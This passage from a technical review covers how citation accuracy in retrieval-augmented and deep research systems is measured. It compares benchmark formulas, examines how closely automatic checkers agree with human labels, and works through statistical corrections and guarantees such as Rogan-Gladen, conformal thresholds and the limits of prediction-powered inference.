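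The share of unsupported claims on the factual questions shows the same gap, at 17% when checked against the summaries and 88% when checked against the originals. Mody calls this "attribution laundering" because an answer gets credit for agreeing with text that another program wrote. One answer stated that the retrieved documents did not mention a certain killer, and it cited a summary containing the same statement. That agreement does not establish whether the documents mentioned him.

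The figure of 0.12 is an unreliable estimate of the true share of good citations. RECOMP keeps no record of where its summary came from, so Mody had to search for the sources afterwards. For each piece of summary, a program took the ten source snippets with the most similar wording and kept each one that supported the piece on its own, according to the entailment model. It found at least one for about 41% of the pieces, and citations to the other pieces received no credit. This search can miss paraphrases, and it fails when a summary sentence draws on several snippets. The same entailment model selected the sources and scored the citations, and no person checked its results.

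Even so, a large gap remained when Mody used a different checker, TRUE, to rescore 100 questions from each collection. On the factual questions, precision was 0.78 against the summaries and 0.13 against the originals, or 0.14 when TRUE also selected the sources.

Citation precision can differ depending on whether citations are checked against shortened passages or the originals. A system can avoid much of this difference by keeping a link to the source. When a program shortened passages by selecting whole sentences and recording where they came from, precision was 0.49 by both checks, close to the 0.51 for uncompressed passages. LLMLingua-2, which deletes individual words, kept no such link in Mody's setup, and its precision was 0.53 against the shortened text and 0.10 against the original.

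Readers who click a citation usually see the original passage, so a score meant to show whether they can verify the answer should be based on the original too. Shortening the passages given to a model can still improve its answer. When Gao and colleagues gave ChatGPT summaries of ten passages instead of five full passages, the share of expected answers that appeared in its text rose from 40.4% to 43.3%, but citation precision fell from 72.5% to 61.8%. Mody found the opposite on the factual questions when a program kept only the most relevant passages, about a fifth of the text. Precision rose from 0.51 to 0.69, while the share of expected answers fell from 0.34 to 0.25.

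### Formulas in current benchmarks

Later work still uses ALCE's scores, sometimes with a different unit or checker. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) applies ALCE's precision and recall to claims instead of sentences and uses a language model as the judge. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* also scores individual claims and combines precision and recall into an F1 score. The 2025 TREC test, described in the *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, kept the weighted scores.

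Evaluations of deep research agents often use a formula from *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a set of 100 research tasks written by experts. A language model pairs each statement in a report with the web address it cites, and removes duplicate pairs that cite the same page for the same fact. A program then downloads each cited page, and the model decides whether the page supports the statement. A report's "citation accuracy" is the share of the remaining pairs that are supported, or zero if the report has no pairs. The benchmark averages this figure over all tasks. Because the program downloads pages after the agent has finished, a correct citation can count as unsupported if the page has changed in the meantime.

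The table compares these formulas and shows what happens when an answer that already has some citations gains a claim without one.

| Score | What counts | Divided by | Effect of an uncited claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE precision | Citations that pass the removal test, if the whole set supports the statement | All citations | None |
| ALCE recall | Sentences that their citations fully support together | All sentences | Lowers the score |
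| TREC weighted precision | 1 for full and 0.5 for partial support from the first citation | Sentences with a citation | None |
| TREC weighted recall | The same | All sentences | Lowers the score |
| DeepResearch Bench citation accuracy | Statements that the cited page supports | Distinct pairs of statement and page | None |
| Ragas faithfulness | Claims that the retrieved passages support | All claims | Depends only on whether a retrieved passage supports it |

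DeepResearch Bench measures citation accuracy but not citation recall, so a report with one correct citation and 50 uncited claims would score 100% for accuracy. Du and colleagues partly make up for this by also reporting "effective citations", the average number of supported pairs per task. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) still uses both measures. The two can rank systems in opposite orders. In data that Du and colleagues collected in April 2025, Perplexity's agent had a citation accuracy of 90.2% and 31 effective citations per task, while Google's Gemini agent had 81.4% and 111. A typical Perplexity report would therefore contain roughly three unsupported citations, and a typical Gemini report about 25.

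## How far automatic checkers agree with human readers

Du and colleagues used a language model to check citations when they compared Perplexity's agent with Gemini's. If this checker made more mistakes on one agent's reports than on the other's, those mistakes could explain part of the nine-point gap in citation accuracy. Researchers test for such errors by running checkers on claims that people have labelled.

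### How checkers reach a verdict

The simplest checkers count shared words. Jaccard overlap is the number of distinct words that appear in both the claim and the passage, divided by the number that appear in either. Suppose the claim is "Ten unused days carry over". The passage "Five unused days carry over" contradicts the claim but shares four of the six distinct words, so it scores 0.67. The passage "Staff may keep ten leftover days for next year" supports the claim but scores only 0.17.

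Embedding checkers measure how closely the embeddings of the claim and the passage point in the same direction. They can match "leftover" with "unused", but they also rate a passage about five days as very similar to one about ten days. BERTScore instead pairs each word of the claim with the most similar word in the passage and averages the similarities.

Entailment models, such as the TRUE model used in ALCE, usually return a probability that the passage implies the claim. Many of them perform poorly on long sources, so a checker called SummaC compares every sentence of the source with every sentence of the generated text and combines the scores. Other checkers are built specifically to compare claims with documents. One of these, MiniCheck, can process 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, while many entailment models are limited to 512.

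Some automatic checkers are language models prompted with plain-language instructions. In the 2024 TREC study, Thakur and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to apply the "according to" test and choose one of three support levels, without an explanation. With other prompts, a model gives a number between 0 and 1.

Because most checkers return a number, researchers often compare them by AUROC, the probability that a checker scores a randomly chosen supported claim above a randomly chosen unsupported one. A perfect checker has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. In their 2026 audit of attribution metrics, Ding and colleagues compared several checkers on 4,000 human labels from VitaminC, a collection of short edited claims. Word overlap, embeddings and BERTScore all had AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.63, while entailment models and MiniCheck had AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.89. The example of the five and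 ten days would lead one to expect this gap.

### The best checker changes with the data

The same audit found a much less clear pattern for the sentences of generated answers. Its main test used AttributionBench, which combines four datasets in which people judged whether the cited evidence supports a sentence. Ding and colleagues ran eight scorers on 1,610 of these human labels, and no scorer came close to the best one on every dataset. The table gives each scorer's AUROC, with a prompted language model in the last row.

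| Scorer | AttributedQA (short claims) | LFQA (long answers) | Stanford-GenSearch | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| Embeddings (MiniLM) | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Embeddings (MPNet) | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Word overlap and MiniLM combined | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| BERTScore | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| Entailment model trained on general text (MNLI) | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.57 |
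| Entailment model trained on fact-checking data (FEVER) | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| MiniCheck | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, prompted, on a sample | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.73 |

Of the eight scorers, the MNLI model was the best on the short claims in AttributedQA but close to chance on the long answers in LFQA, where BERTScore reached 0.91. Kendall's tau between the scorers' rankings on the two datasets was −0.64, on a scale from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse order. A developer who picked a scorer from its results on short claims would therefore probably have picked a poor one for long answers.

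Long evidence may partly explain the MNLI model's failure, since the evidence averaged 103 words in AttributedQA and 321 in LFQA. But letting the model read twice as many tokens did not help. The other entailment model and MiniCheck did much better on the same data, so the problem is not common to all entailment models. Long answers alone do not explain it either, because the MNLI model ranked first, with 0.80, on HAGRID, a separate dataset with long answers but short cited quotations. With evidence of similar length, it still scored 0.93 on AttributedQA and 0.60 on ExpertQA. The researchers do not settle on a cause.

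They repeated the test on eight other datasets with 7,336 labelled pairs. Four scorers each came first on at least one dataset, and the MNLI model's AUROC ranged from 0.49 to 0.95.

MiniCheck was the safest single scorer to use across the four AttributionBench datasets, falling short of the best scorer for each by 0.044 on average. This is a small loss, but a developer would need results from all four datasets to know that. Ding and colleagues therefore tested a rule that a developer could follow in advance: take the scorer with the best average on three datasets and use it on the fourth. When LFQA was the fourth, this meant using the MNLI model, which scored 0.38 below BERTScore. When AttributedQA was the fourth, it meant using BERTScore, which scored 0.21 below the MNLI model. The average loss over the four datasets was 0.172. Ding and colleagues advise having people label a sample of the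 data at hand and testing the candidate scorers on it.

The prompted judge, Claude Opus 4.8, had no such collapse, but it was not the best on every dataset. It cost about 100 times as much and can return different scores for the same input. It gave no valid score for 72 of the 480 sampled items, and counting those as 0.5 lowers its range from 0.73–0.92 to 0.71–0.89. The judge ran only on this sample, while the eight other scorers ran on the full datasets, so small differences between the judge and the others mean little.

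The audit measured how well a scorer separates individual supported sentences from unsupported ones. Its most important limit is that it did not test how well scorers rank whole systems. Random mistakes could largely cancel out when a developer averages over thousands of sentences, and a mediocre scorer would then still put two systems in the right order. Mistakes that fall mostly on one system, perhaps because it writes longer sentences or cites longer pages, would not cancel out. The human labels also covered only English text.

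### Partial support is the hard part

These tests allow only a yes or no answer. An earlier study, *A Comparative Analysis of Faithfulness Metrics and Humans in Citation Evaluation* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), used three levels of support. It ran seven checkers on 12,681 pairs of statements and citations from Liu and colleagues' audit of search engines. Because the checkers could not label support as partial, the study tested them on two levels at a time.

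| Levels to tell apart | AutoAIS (entailment) | BERTScore (similarity) |
|---|---|---|
| Full support and no support | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Full support and partial support | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Partial support and no support | 0.74 | 0.80 |

AutoAIS, an entailment model with 11 billion parameters, had the highest average AUROC of the seven checkers, only slightly ahead of BERTScore. Both distinguished good citations from useless ones but did much worse on citations that support only part of a sentence, where human annotators also disagree most.

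Most of the cited web pages were too long for the checkers, so the researchers cut them into pieces of at most 150 words and used the annotators' marked evidence to find the supporting pieces. When the checkers had to pick the best piece themselves, BARTScore moved from fourth place to first and AutoAIS dropped to third. BARTScore measures how likely a language model is to write the statement given the source. The study did not include prompted language models, so its figures describe an older generation of checkers.

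### People and models at TREC

The largest comparison between prompted judges and trained human assessors comes from TREC. Thakur and colleagues found that GPT-4o and NIST's assessors chose the same label on a three-level scale for 56% of the 6,742 pairs that the assessors labelled without seeing GPT-4o's labels. Agreement was 72% on another 4,165 pairs, where the assessors saw GPT-4o's label first. The higher figure is not stronger evidence for the judge, because people who see a suggested answer tend to keep it unless it is plainly wrong.

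Even the 56% flatters GPT-4o somewhat. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, object to exact-match agreement as a test of judges because some matches occur by chance. Here, two judges who used the three labels as often as GPT-4o and the assessors did, but assigned them at random, would have matched 34% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which removes such matches, comes to

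κ = (0.56 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34) ≈ 0.33,

where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

GPT-4o was also more lenient than the assessors. It found no support in 18% of the pairs, while they found none in 35%. If partial support counts as half, GPT-4o's labels give a support rate of 64% and the assessors' labels give 53%, so reporting GPT-4o's figure would overstate the assessors' rate by 11 points.

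Its ranking of systems was much better. Kendall's tau between GPT-4o's and the assessors' scores for the submitted systems was above 0.79, meaning the two put roughly nine out of ten pairs of systems in the same order. The leniency applied to nearly every system, so it raised the scores without changing the order much. According to the *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, the open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B also ordered whole systems much as the assessors did, though its scores matched theirs less closely on single questions. The submissions came from many teams and varied widely in quality. Two versions of one company's product may be much closer in quality, and a checker could easily get their order wrong.

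An automatic judge that ranks systems well on one task may not do so on another. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026) describes a judge for a TREC task on the trustworthiness of news, in which systems propose questions that a reader should ask. The judge's ranking of 33 submissions had a tau of 0.678 with the official human ranking.

Until recently, the organisers of each TREC task chose their own judge, with little evidence that it was the best available. TREC now runs an exercise called Auto-Judge to compare judges (TREC, 2026). Participants receive the answers of competing systems before the human assessments are ready, and their judges predict a score for each system. The answers are new, so a judge cannot have memorised the results. The organisers then rank the judges by how well their predictions correlate with the human scores. In *Auto-Judge*, Farzi,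 Hagen and colleagues (2026) present a benchmark for comparing judges of cited answers across tasks. A judge whose scores for systems correlate well with human scores could still mislabel many individual citations, as GPT-4o did in 2024.

### Errors from missing evidence

Some of a checker's mistakes depend more on what it is shown than on how capable it is. In an example from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and answered that they did not contain enough information. A judge that saw only this answer found no fault with it in three attempts. When the same judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price range per square foot.

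Three researchers at the company Hosho tested automatic judges with and without the source document on 1,100 claims that humans had labeled. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of bad claims a judge flags and the share of good claims it leaves alone, where 0.5 is chance. Three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but it scored lower without the document than the cheapest did with it.

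Citation checkers often receive only part of the evidence. The prompt in the audit by Ding and colleagues cut the evidence off after 1,500 characters, or roughly 250 words. The evidence in LFQA averaged 321 words, so some of the judge's errors there may concern text it never received. At TREC, both GPT-4o and the human assessors received only the first passage cited for each sentence.

Giving a checker the wrong evidence can cause more false alarms than giving it none. Kumar and colleagues counted 7.5 false alarms per error-free answer with the true source, 12.4 with no source, and 20.9 with a source belonging to another question.

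When given only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text, the checker still found 91% of the marked errors, compared with 93% with the full source, but it raised more false alarms. These results on sources are less certain than those on the 1,100 claims, because a second language model decided whether each error the checker reported matched one that people had marked, and no person reviewed its decisions.

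### Have stronger judges closed the gap?

Supporters of automatic evaluation can argue that GPT-4o is old and its successors are much better, and the audit gives this some support. On ExpertQA, Claude Opus 4.8 reached 0.73, while none of the eight cheaper scorers got above 0.62. Better instructions may also help. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) report that a judge improves substantially when it is also given examples of errors that people have marked. They developed this method at Vectara, a company that publishes a ranking of models by how often they make unsupported statements.

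Other results suggest that part of the gap remains. Opus 4.8 was one of three judges in the study by Kumar and colleagues, and when the judges were given the document, their results were within 0.02 of each other. A small entailment model that compared each claim with each piece of evidence found 92.7% of the marked errors in retrieval-augmented answers, about as many as the language model's 91.5%, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. It failed on news summaries, where its balanced accuracy was 0.522, because summaries paraphrase so much. Newer models may do better, but a higher price or larger size is not enough reason to assume so.

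A second model cannot replace human labels. Ding and colleagues had Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 label the same 160 items from AttributionBench. The two models agreed closely with each other (κ = 0.83) but only moderately with people (κ ≈ 0.47). They matched the human label about nine times in ten on short factual claims, but only about six times in ten on ExpertQA. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval*, whose faithfulness scores came from a single uncalibrated judge, proposes using several judges. That would reduce random errors, but judges that make the same mistake would still agree with each other.

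### The limit set by human disagreement

When two models agree with each other and disagree with a person, the person may be wrong. Thakur and colleagues tested this by having another person recheck 537 pairs on which GPT-4o and the NIST assessor had disagreed. Among pairs the assessors labelled from scratch, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the assessor 31% of the time, and otherwise chose the third label. Some assessors had overlooked a statement in the middle of a passage. One marked "no support" for a sentence saying that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19, although the passage gave both ages. Others seemed to rely on what they already knew. GPT-4o made different mistakes, such as ignoring the end of a sentence or giving partial credit to a passage that was only on the same theme.

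The recheck covered only disagreements, and one person's opinion does not settle which side was right, but the result gives a rough estimate of how often two people would agree on this task. If the second person had accepted every label on which GPT-4o and the assessor agreed, that person would have matched the assessors on 56% of all pairs plus 31% of the remaining 44%, or about 70%. The true figure is probably lower, since a careful reader would reject some of the shared labels too. The right comparison for GPT-4o's 56% is therefore about 70% rather than 100%.

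Label errors also limit the AUROC a checker can reach. If half the claims in a dataset are supported and 10% of the labels are wrong at random, a perfect checker would score 0.90. The best results on AttributedQA could be close to the maximum its labels allow or well below it, depending on how many of those labels are wrong.

Taking the majority verdict of several annotators removes many random errors but not shared habits, such as passing a text because most of it is right. A checker that also passes such texts will agree with the labels more often than one that catches the unsupported part, so a test based on those labels will rank the worse checker first.

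## What the published bounds guarantee, and under which conditions

A developer who knows how often a checker makes each kind of mistake can correct its average result without knowing which verdicts are wrong. Another method sets a threshold so that the checker catches a chosen share of bad citations. Both methods have mathematical proofs, and both depend on human labels from cases like those the checker will be used on.

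### Correcting a support rate for checker errors

Let θ be the share of citations that are truly supported, with human labels as the standard. Let q1 be the checker's sensitivity, the share of supported citations that it passes, and q0 its specificity, the share of unsupported citations that it flags. Let p be the share of all citations in a sample that the checker passes.

A citation can pass in two ways. Either it is supported and the checker recognizes this, which happens with probability θ·q1, or it is unsupported and the checker misses the problem, which happens with probability (1 − θ)(1 − q0). The average value of p over many samples, written E[p], is the sum of the two:

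E[p] = θ·q1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0) = (q1 + q0 − 1)θ + (1 − q0).

Solving for θ, with the observed p in place of its average, gives an estimate of the true support rate:

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q1 + q0 − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, which have the same two kinds of error. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models that grade answers. The denominator, Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that passes supported and unsupported citations equally often.

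In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured q1 and q0 for five checkers on 208 claim-passage pairs from SciFact, a collection of scientific claims with human labels. The last column of the table shows the formula's result for a system in which 85% of citations are truly supported.

| Checker | q1 | q0 | Share it would pass |
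|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B, a small model trained to judge citations | 0.90 | 0.54 | 83% |
| The checker from OpenScholar, a system that answers questions from papers | 0.50 | 0.92 | 44% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.46 | 0.92 | 40% |
| Ragas | 0.30 | 0.96 | 26% |
| DeBERTa, an entailment model | 0.25 | 0.97 | 22% |

GPT-4o's figure is 0.85 × 0.46 + 0.15 × 0.08 = 0.403. Applying the correction to 0.403 recovers the original 0.85, since (0.403 + 0.92 − 1) / 0.38 = 0.85.

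AttrScore's 83% looks nearly right only because its mistakes roughly cancel. Out of 100 citations, it would reject eight or nine supported ones and pass about seven unsupported ones. If only half the citations were supported, it would pass 68%.

An imperfect checker also shrinks the measured differences between systems. When q1 and q0 are the same for two systems, their order stays the same, but a true gap of 10 points appears as 10 × J points, or 4.4 with AttrScore and 3.8 with GPT-4o. This helps explain how GPT-4o could rank the TREC systems well while overstating their support rates.

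### How many human labels the correction needs

In practice, people have to label some citations before anyone can estimate q1 and q0. Suppose they label m1 supported citations and m0 unsupported ones, and the checker alone judges another n. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected estimate as approximately

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ²·q1(1 − q1)/m1 ] / (q1 + q0 − 1)².

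The first term comes from sampling error in the checker's pass rate, and the other two from uncertainty about the checker's error rates. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of this variance on either side of the estimate. Lee and colleagues add small adjustments that make the interval more reliable when there are few labels.

Running the checker on more citations shrinks only the first term. For example, a developer might have a random sample of 200 labelled citations, 170 supported and 30 not, and an n so large that the first term is negligible. If the SciFact rates hold and θ is 0.85, the interval is about ±11 points with AttrScore and ±17 with GPT-4o. If the developer instead ignores the checker and reports the share of the 200 that people found supported, the interval is ±5 points. The correction would need roughly 900 labels with AttrScore, or 2,400 with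 GPT-4o, to match that.

In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 labels are enough to bring the full width of the interval below 10 points. But the checker in that example passes 30% of the answers and would pass 30% even if none were correct, so the estimate is zero and the part of the interval below zero is cut off. An estimate further from zero would need more labels for the same precision.

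The correction does better with an accurate checker. If q1 and q0 are equal, the correction cannot match plain human labelling at any value of θ unless both are at least 0.85. When θ is 0.85, both must be about 0.91. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough for the correction to beat plain human labelling. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier test.

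Unlike an old human average, the correction still works if the support rate changes, as long as q1 and q0 stay the same. A team could in principle label citations once and keep correcting the checker's results as its product improves.

### Checkers disagree about what to flag

Goo and colleagues also ran the five checkers on answers that four open models wrote to scientific questions. The models either worked without retrieval or followed the instructions of OpenScholar or PaperQA2, another system for answering questions from papers. The measured share of unsupported citations ranged from about 3% to about 18%. Part of this range comes from differences between the setups, but on identical outputs the strictest checker still gave a rate three to six times that of the most lenient.

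Three of the checkers then judged the same 300 cited sentences. Agreement between any two of them on which sentences to flag was only 0.27 to 0.30, measured as twice the number of sentences both flagged divided by the two checkers' combined number of flags. The same measure for sentences they passed was 0.90 to 0.96.

The published rates imply that AttrScore flagged 13 sentences, GPT-4o 20 and DeBERTa 53. AttrScore and DeBERTa flagged nine of the same sentences, so their agreement was 2 × 9 / (13 + 53) = 0.27. DeBERTa's greater strictness explains much of their disagreement, because it also flagged most of the sentences AttrScore did. AttrScore and GPT-4o flagged similar numbers of sentences but only five of the same ones, so a developer who switched from one to the other would send mostly different sentences for review.

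### A guaranteed catch rate

Goo and colleagues therefore provide a guarantee that works with whichever checker a developer chooses. They use conformal prediction, a general method for turning scores into error bounds. The checker must score each citation, with higher scores meaning that support is more likely. The procedure sets a threshold τ to catch a chosen share of unsupported citations and flags every citation that scores at or below τ.

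Suppose the target is 90% and people have identified 25 unsupported citations. The proof goes as follows.

1. Sort the 25 scores from lowest to highest.
2. Compute k = (25 + 1) × 0.90 = 23.4, and round up to 24. Set τ to the 24th score.
3. Take a new unsupported citation and add its score to the list, making 26. If the new citation comes from the same source of cases as the other 25, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 26 places.
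4. The procedure flags it if it lands in one of the first 24 places, since its score is then no higher than τ. It misses it only in places 25 and 26.
5. The probability of catching it is therefore 24/26, or 92.3%, which is above the target.

Ties can't weaken the guarantee, because the rule also flags a score equal to τ. The proof assumes nothing about the checker's accuracy or the distribution of its scores. It needs only the assumption in step 3, exchangeability, which means that the new case and the calibration cases could have come in any order. A poor checker would still meet the target, but it would also flag many good citations.

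When Goo and colleagues tested the rule with 25 calibration cases, it caught 92.2% on average. A threshold set at the 90% point of the 25 scores, without the correction for sample size, caught 84.8%. With about 200 cases, the two rules gave nearly the same result.

The 92.3% is an average over all the sets of 25 cases that people might have labelled, but a developer has only one set. If the cases are independent and the scores have no ties, about 27% of such sets would give a threshold with a true catch rate below 90%, and about 3% would give one below 80%. A shortfall that large becomes less likely with more calibration cases.

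The guarantee covers unsupported citations as a group. It does not give the share of unflagged citations that are unsupported, because that share also depends on how many citations were unsupported to begin with.

In the full procedure, the program first tries to repair a citation that fails the check by looking for a better passage among those the system retrieved. In one test, a simple word-matching search ranked the right passage first for 69% of questions. The same checker must then approve the replacement. The proof above covers flagging the original citation, but not replacements that the checker accepts.

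### When the new cases are harder

The calibration cases came from QASA, a dataset of questions about research papers, in which people marked the passages that support each answer. The unsupported examples paired answers with other passages from the same paper, and AttrScore gave them an average score of 0.20. SciFact's unsupported claims are harder to spot because the passage is on the right topic but contradicts the claim or fails to establish it. AttrScore gave those an average score of 0.50.

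A threshold that caught 90% of the unsupported citations in the QASA examples caught only 37% of those in the SciFact examples. The SciFact estimate rests on 71 cases, but even the top of its 95% confidence interval is 48%. If 15 of every hundred citations are unsupported, 1.5 per hundred would go undetected at the QASA rate and about 9.5 at the SciFact rate.

With the target raised to 98%, the threshold still caught only 61% of the harder SciFact cases. Recalibrating on those cases restored the 90% catch rate, but the procedure then flagged about 46% of the citations in the answers under study. The original threshold had flagged about 3% of OpenScholar's citations and 6% of PaperQA2's. Goo and colleagues regard the SciFact cases as close to the hardest a system would meet, so the catch rate in ordinary use is probably between 37% and 90%.

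They advise developers to label at least 200 flagged citations from their own system and recalibrate on those. This would set the threshold too low, because the unsupported citations with the highest scores escape flagging and are left out of the sample. The sample has to be random and include unflagged citations, which makes it expensive. If 15% of citations are unsupported, people would have to label more than 1,300 to find 200 unsupported ones.

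### Error rates that do not carry over

The same 300 sentences show a problem with the Rogan-Gladen correction. The next table compares the flags expected from the SciFact rates with the flags the checkers raised, then applies the correction to the results.

| Checker | Predicted flags if 85% are supported | Predicted flags if all are supported | Actual flags | "Corrected" support rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
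| AttrScore-3B | 17% | 10% | 4% | 114% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 54% | 7% | 226% |
| DeBERTa | 78% | 75% | 18% | 361% |

A checker that wrongly rejects 54% of good citations should flag 54% of citations even if all of them are good, but GPT-4o flagged 7%. The corrected support rates are impossible, so at least one of the SciFact error rates for each checker must have been wrong for these sentences. A likely reason is that a model writing from a passage stays close to the passage's wording, which makes support easier to recognize than in SciFact.

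Impossible results at least warn the developer that something is wrong. Software that cuts off estimates at 100% would remove the warning, and smaller shifts produce believable numbers that are still wrong. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the size of the error. If the checker's true rates on the new answers are q1* and q0*, the corrected estimate settles at θ plus

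[ θ(q1* − q1) + (1 − θ)(q0 − q0*) ] / (q1 + q0 − 1).

Suppose GPT-4o's q1 is 0.50 on the new answers instead of the calibrated 0.46, and nothing else has changed. If θ is 0.85, the estimate is too high by 0.85 × 0.04 / 0.38, or about 9 percentage points. More labels from the old setting would narrow the interval but would not correct this error.

Comparisons between systems are especially vulnerable to differences in how a judge errs on each system's answers. Lee and colleagues assume that a judge makes the same errors whichever model wrote the answer, but acknowledge that length or style could break this assumption. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested the assumption on exam questions. On biology questions, one judge's J was 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 and 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5. In one case, using a single set of error rates for two models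 made the corrected comparison favor the worse model with high confidence. On mathematics questions, the judge's two J values were closer, at 0.40 and 0.52.

Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each system and checking whether the values differ, though this requires some of the labels that the correction was supposed to save. If some kinds of citation never appear in the calibration data, Ameur and colleagues recommend reporting a range instead of a single figure. For example, if 20% of a system's citations are to long legal documents and nobody has tested the checker on those, the support rate could lie anywhere in a range 20 percentage points wide.

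### How far a checker can stretch human labels

A developer can avoid assumptions about old error rates by having people label a random sample of the current answers. The simplest estimate of this kind is

θ = (checker's pass rate on all citations) + (average of human label minus checker verdict on the labelled ones),

where labels and verdicts are 1 for supported and 0 for unsupported. If the checker passes 83% of citations and people find that it was 2 points too low on the labelled sample, the estimate is 85%. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. A refined version gives the checker less weight when its verdicts follow the human labels poorly. With the best weight, it is never less precise than the human labels alone.

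Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved how much such methods can gain. People label a random sample, and the checker judges that sample and as many further cases as anyone likes. Let a be the share of cases on which the checker agrees with the human label. If

0.5 ≤ a ≤ θ,

then no unbiased method can do better than human labels alone on a sample twice as large. An unbiased method is one whose estimates are right on average. The proof has two parts. First, the gain is at most 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between checker verdicts and human labels. Second, the condition on a forces ρ² to be no more than one half.

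For citations, the condition means that the checker makes at least as many mistakes as there are unsupported citations. Suppose 15 of 100 citations are unsupported and the checker makes 15 mistakes. In a good case, it catches all 15 unsupported citations and wrongly flags 15 supported ones, so only half its flags are correct. The gain is at most a factor of 1.7, which makes 200 labels equivalent to at most 340.

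Both AttrScore and GPT-4o meet the condition if the SciFact rates hold and θ is 0.85. AttrScore agrees with the human label on 85% of citations and has a gain of at most 1.22, while GPT-4o agrees on 53% and has a gain of at most 1.08. Two hundred labels would be equivalent to at most about 243 with AttrScore and 217 with GPT-4o.

A more accurate checker can reduce the need for human labels by more than a factor of two. Dorner and colleagues show that if the checker makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the system under test, the limit becomes 2/ε. For example, if a checker is wrong on 5% of citations and 15% of the system's citations are unsupported, the limit is 6. If the system improves until only 5% of its citations are unsupported, the limit falls to 2. Human labels therefore become harder to replace as answer systems improve, unless checkers improve at the same pace.

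In experiments with language models from 2024, the possible gain on a multiple-choice exam and on a test of chatbot answers nearly always stayed below two, except when strong models judged weaker ones. High agreement with people did not ensure a large gain or a correct ranking. A judge that agrees with people 90% of the time can still score one system 10 points too high and another 10 points too low, enough to reverse a true gap of just under 20 points.

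The theorem covers only unbiased methods, so a method that accepts some bias may do better. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the support rate and the judge's error rates together, keeping the error rates within a range that the human labels make plausible. This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%, or 30% when cases were also grouped by the judge's confidence. The gains were largest when labels were scarce, but they are much smaller than the savings from doing without human labels.

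Choosing which cases to label can also help. Ameur and colleagues make human checks more likely where the judge's verdict is less informative, and weight each labelled case by one over its chance of selection. The estimate stays unbiased even if the judge's errors differ between systems. In a partly simulated test with four agents, the standard correction was off by as much as 24.5 points and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 trials. With random human checks, the average error for each agent was below 0.3 points.

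They also tested what happens when a team rechecks its results as labels come in. When ordinary 95% intervals were recalculated after every case, only 53.5% of runs had intervals that all contained the true value. A team that stops labelling as soon as the interval looks good enough can therefore be overconfident. With intervals built for repeated checking, that figure rose to 99.5%, but the intervals were wider.

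### Bias that more data cannot reveal

Without human labels, a checker's pass rate does not determine how many citations are supported. A perfect checker would pass 40% of citations if 40% were supported, but GPT-4o, with its SciFact error rates, would pass the same share if 85% were supported. Checking another million citations would measure the pass rate more precisely but would not rule out either explanation.

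Adding checkers can solve this problem, but only under a strong assumption. Ameur and colleagues show that three checkers are enough if each does better than chance and their mistakes are independent among cases of the same type with the same true label. The pattern of agreement among the three then determines the support rate and each checker's error rates. Two checkers are generally too few, because they provide only three measurable quantities for five unknowns.

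Language models often make the same mistakes, which breaks the assumption of independence. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested panels of repeated votes from one model. Predictions of panel accuracy were typically off by 8 to 9 percentage points when they assumed independent errors, and by less than one point when they allowed for shared errors. Ameur and colleagues found in simulations that the three-checker method became about four times less accurate as shared errors increased, while a method that used human labels on 10% of cases remained accurate.

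Many evaluations ask a judge which of two answers is better, and these have a similar problem. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, study judges that favor longer or more elaborate answers. Let u be an answer's quality, x its length, and c the effect of length on the judge's choice. In their model, the chance that answer 1 beats answer 2 depends on

(u1 − u2) + c(x1 − x2).

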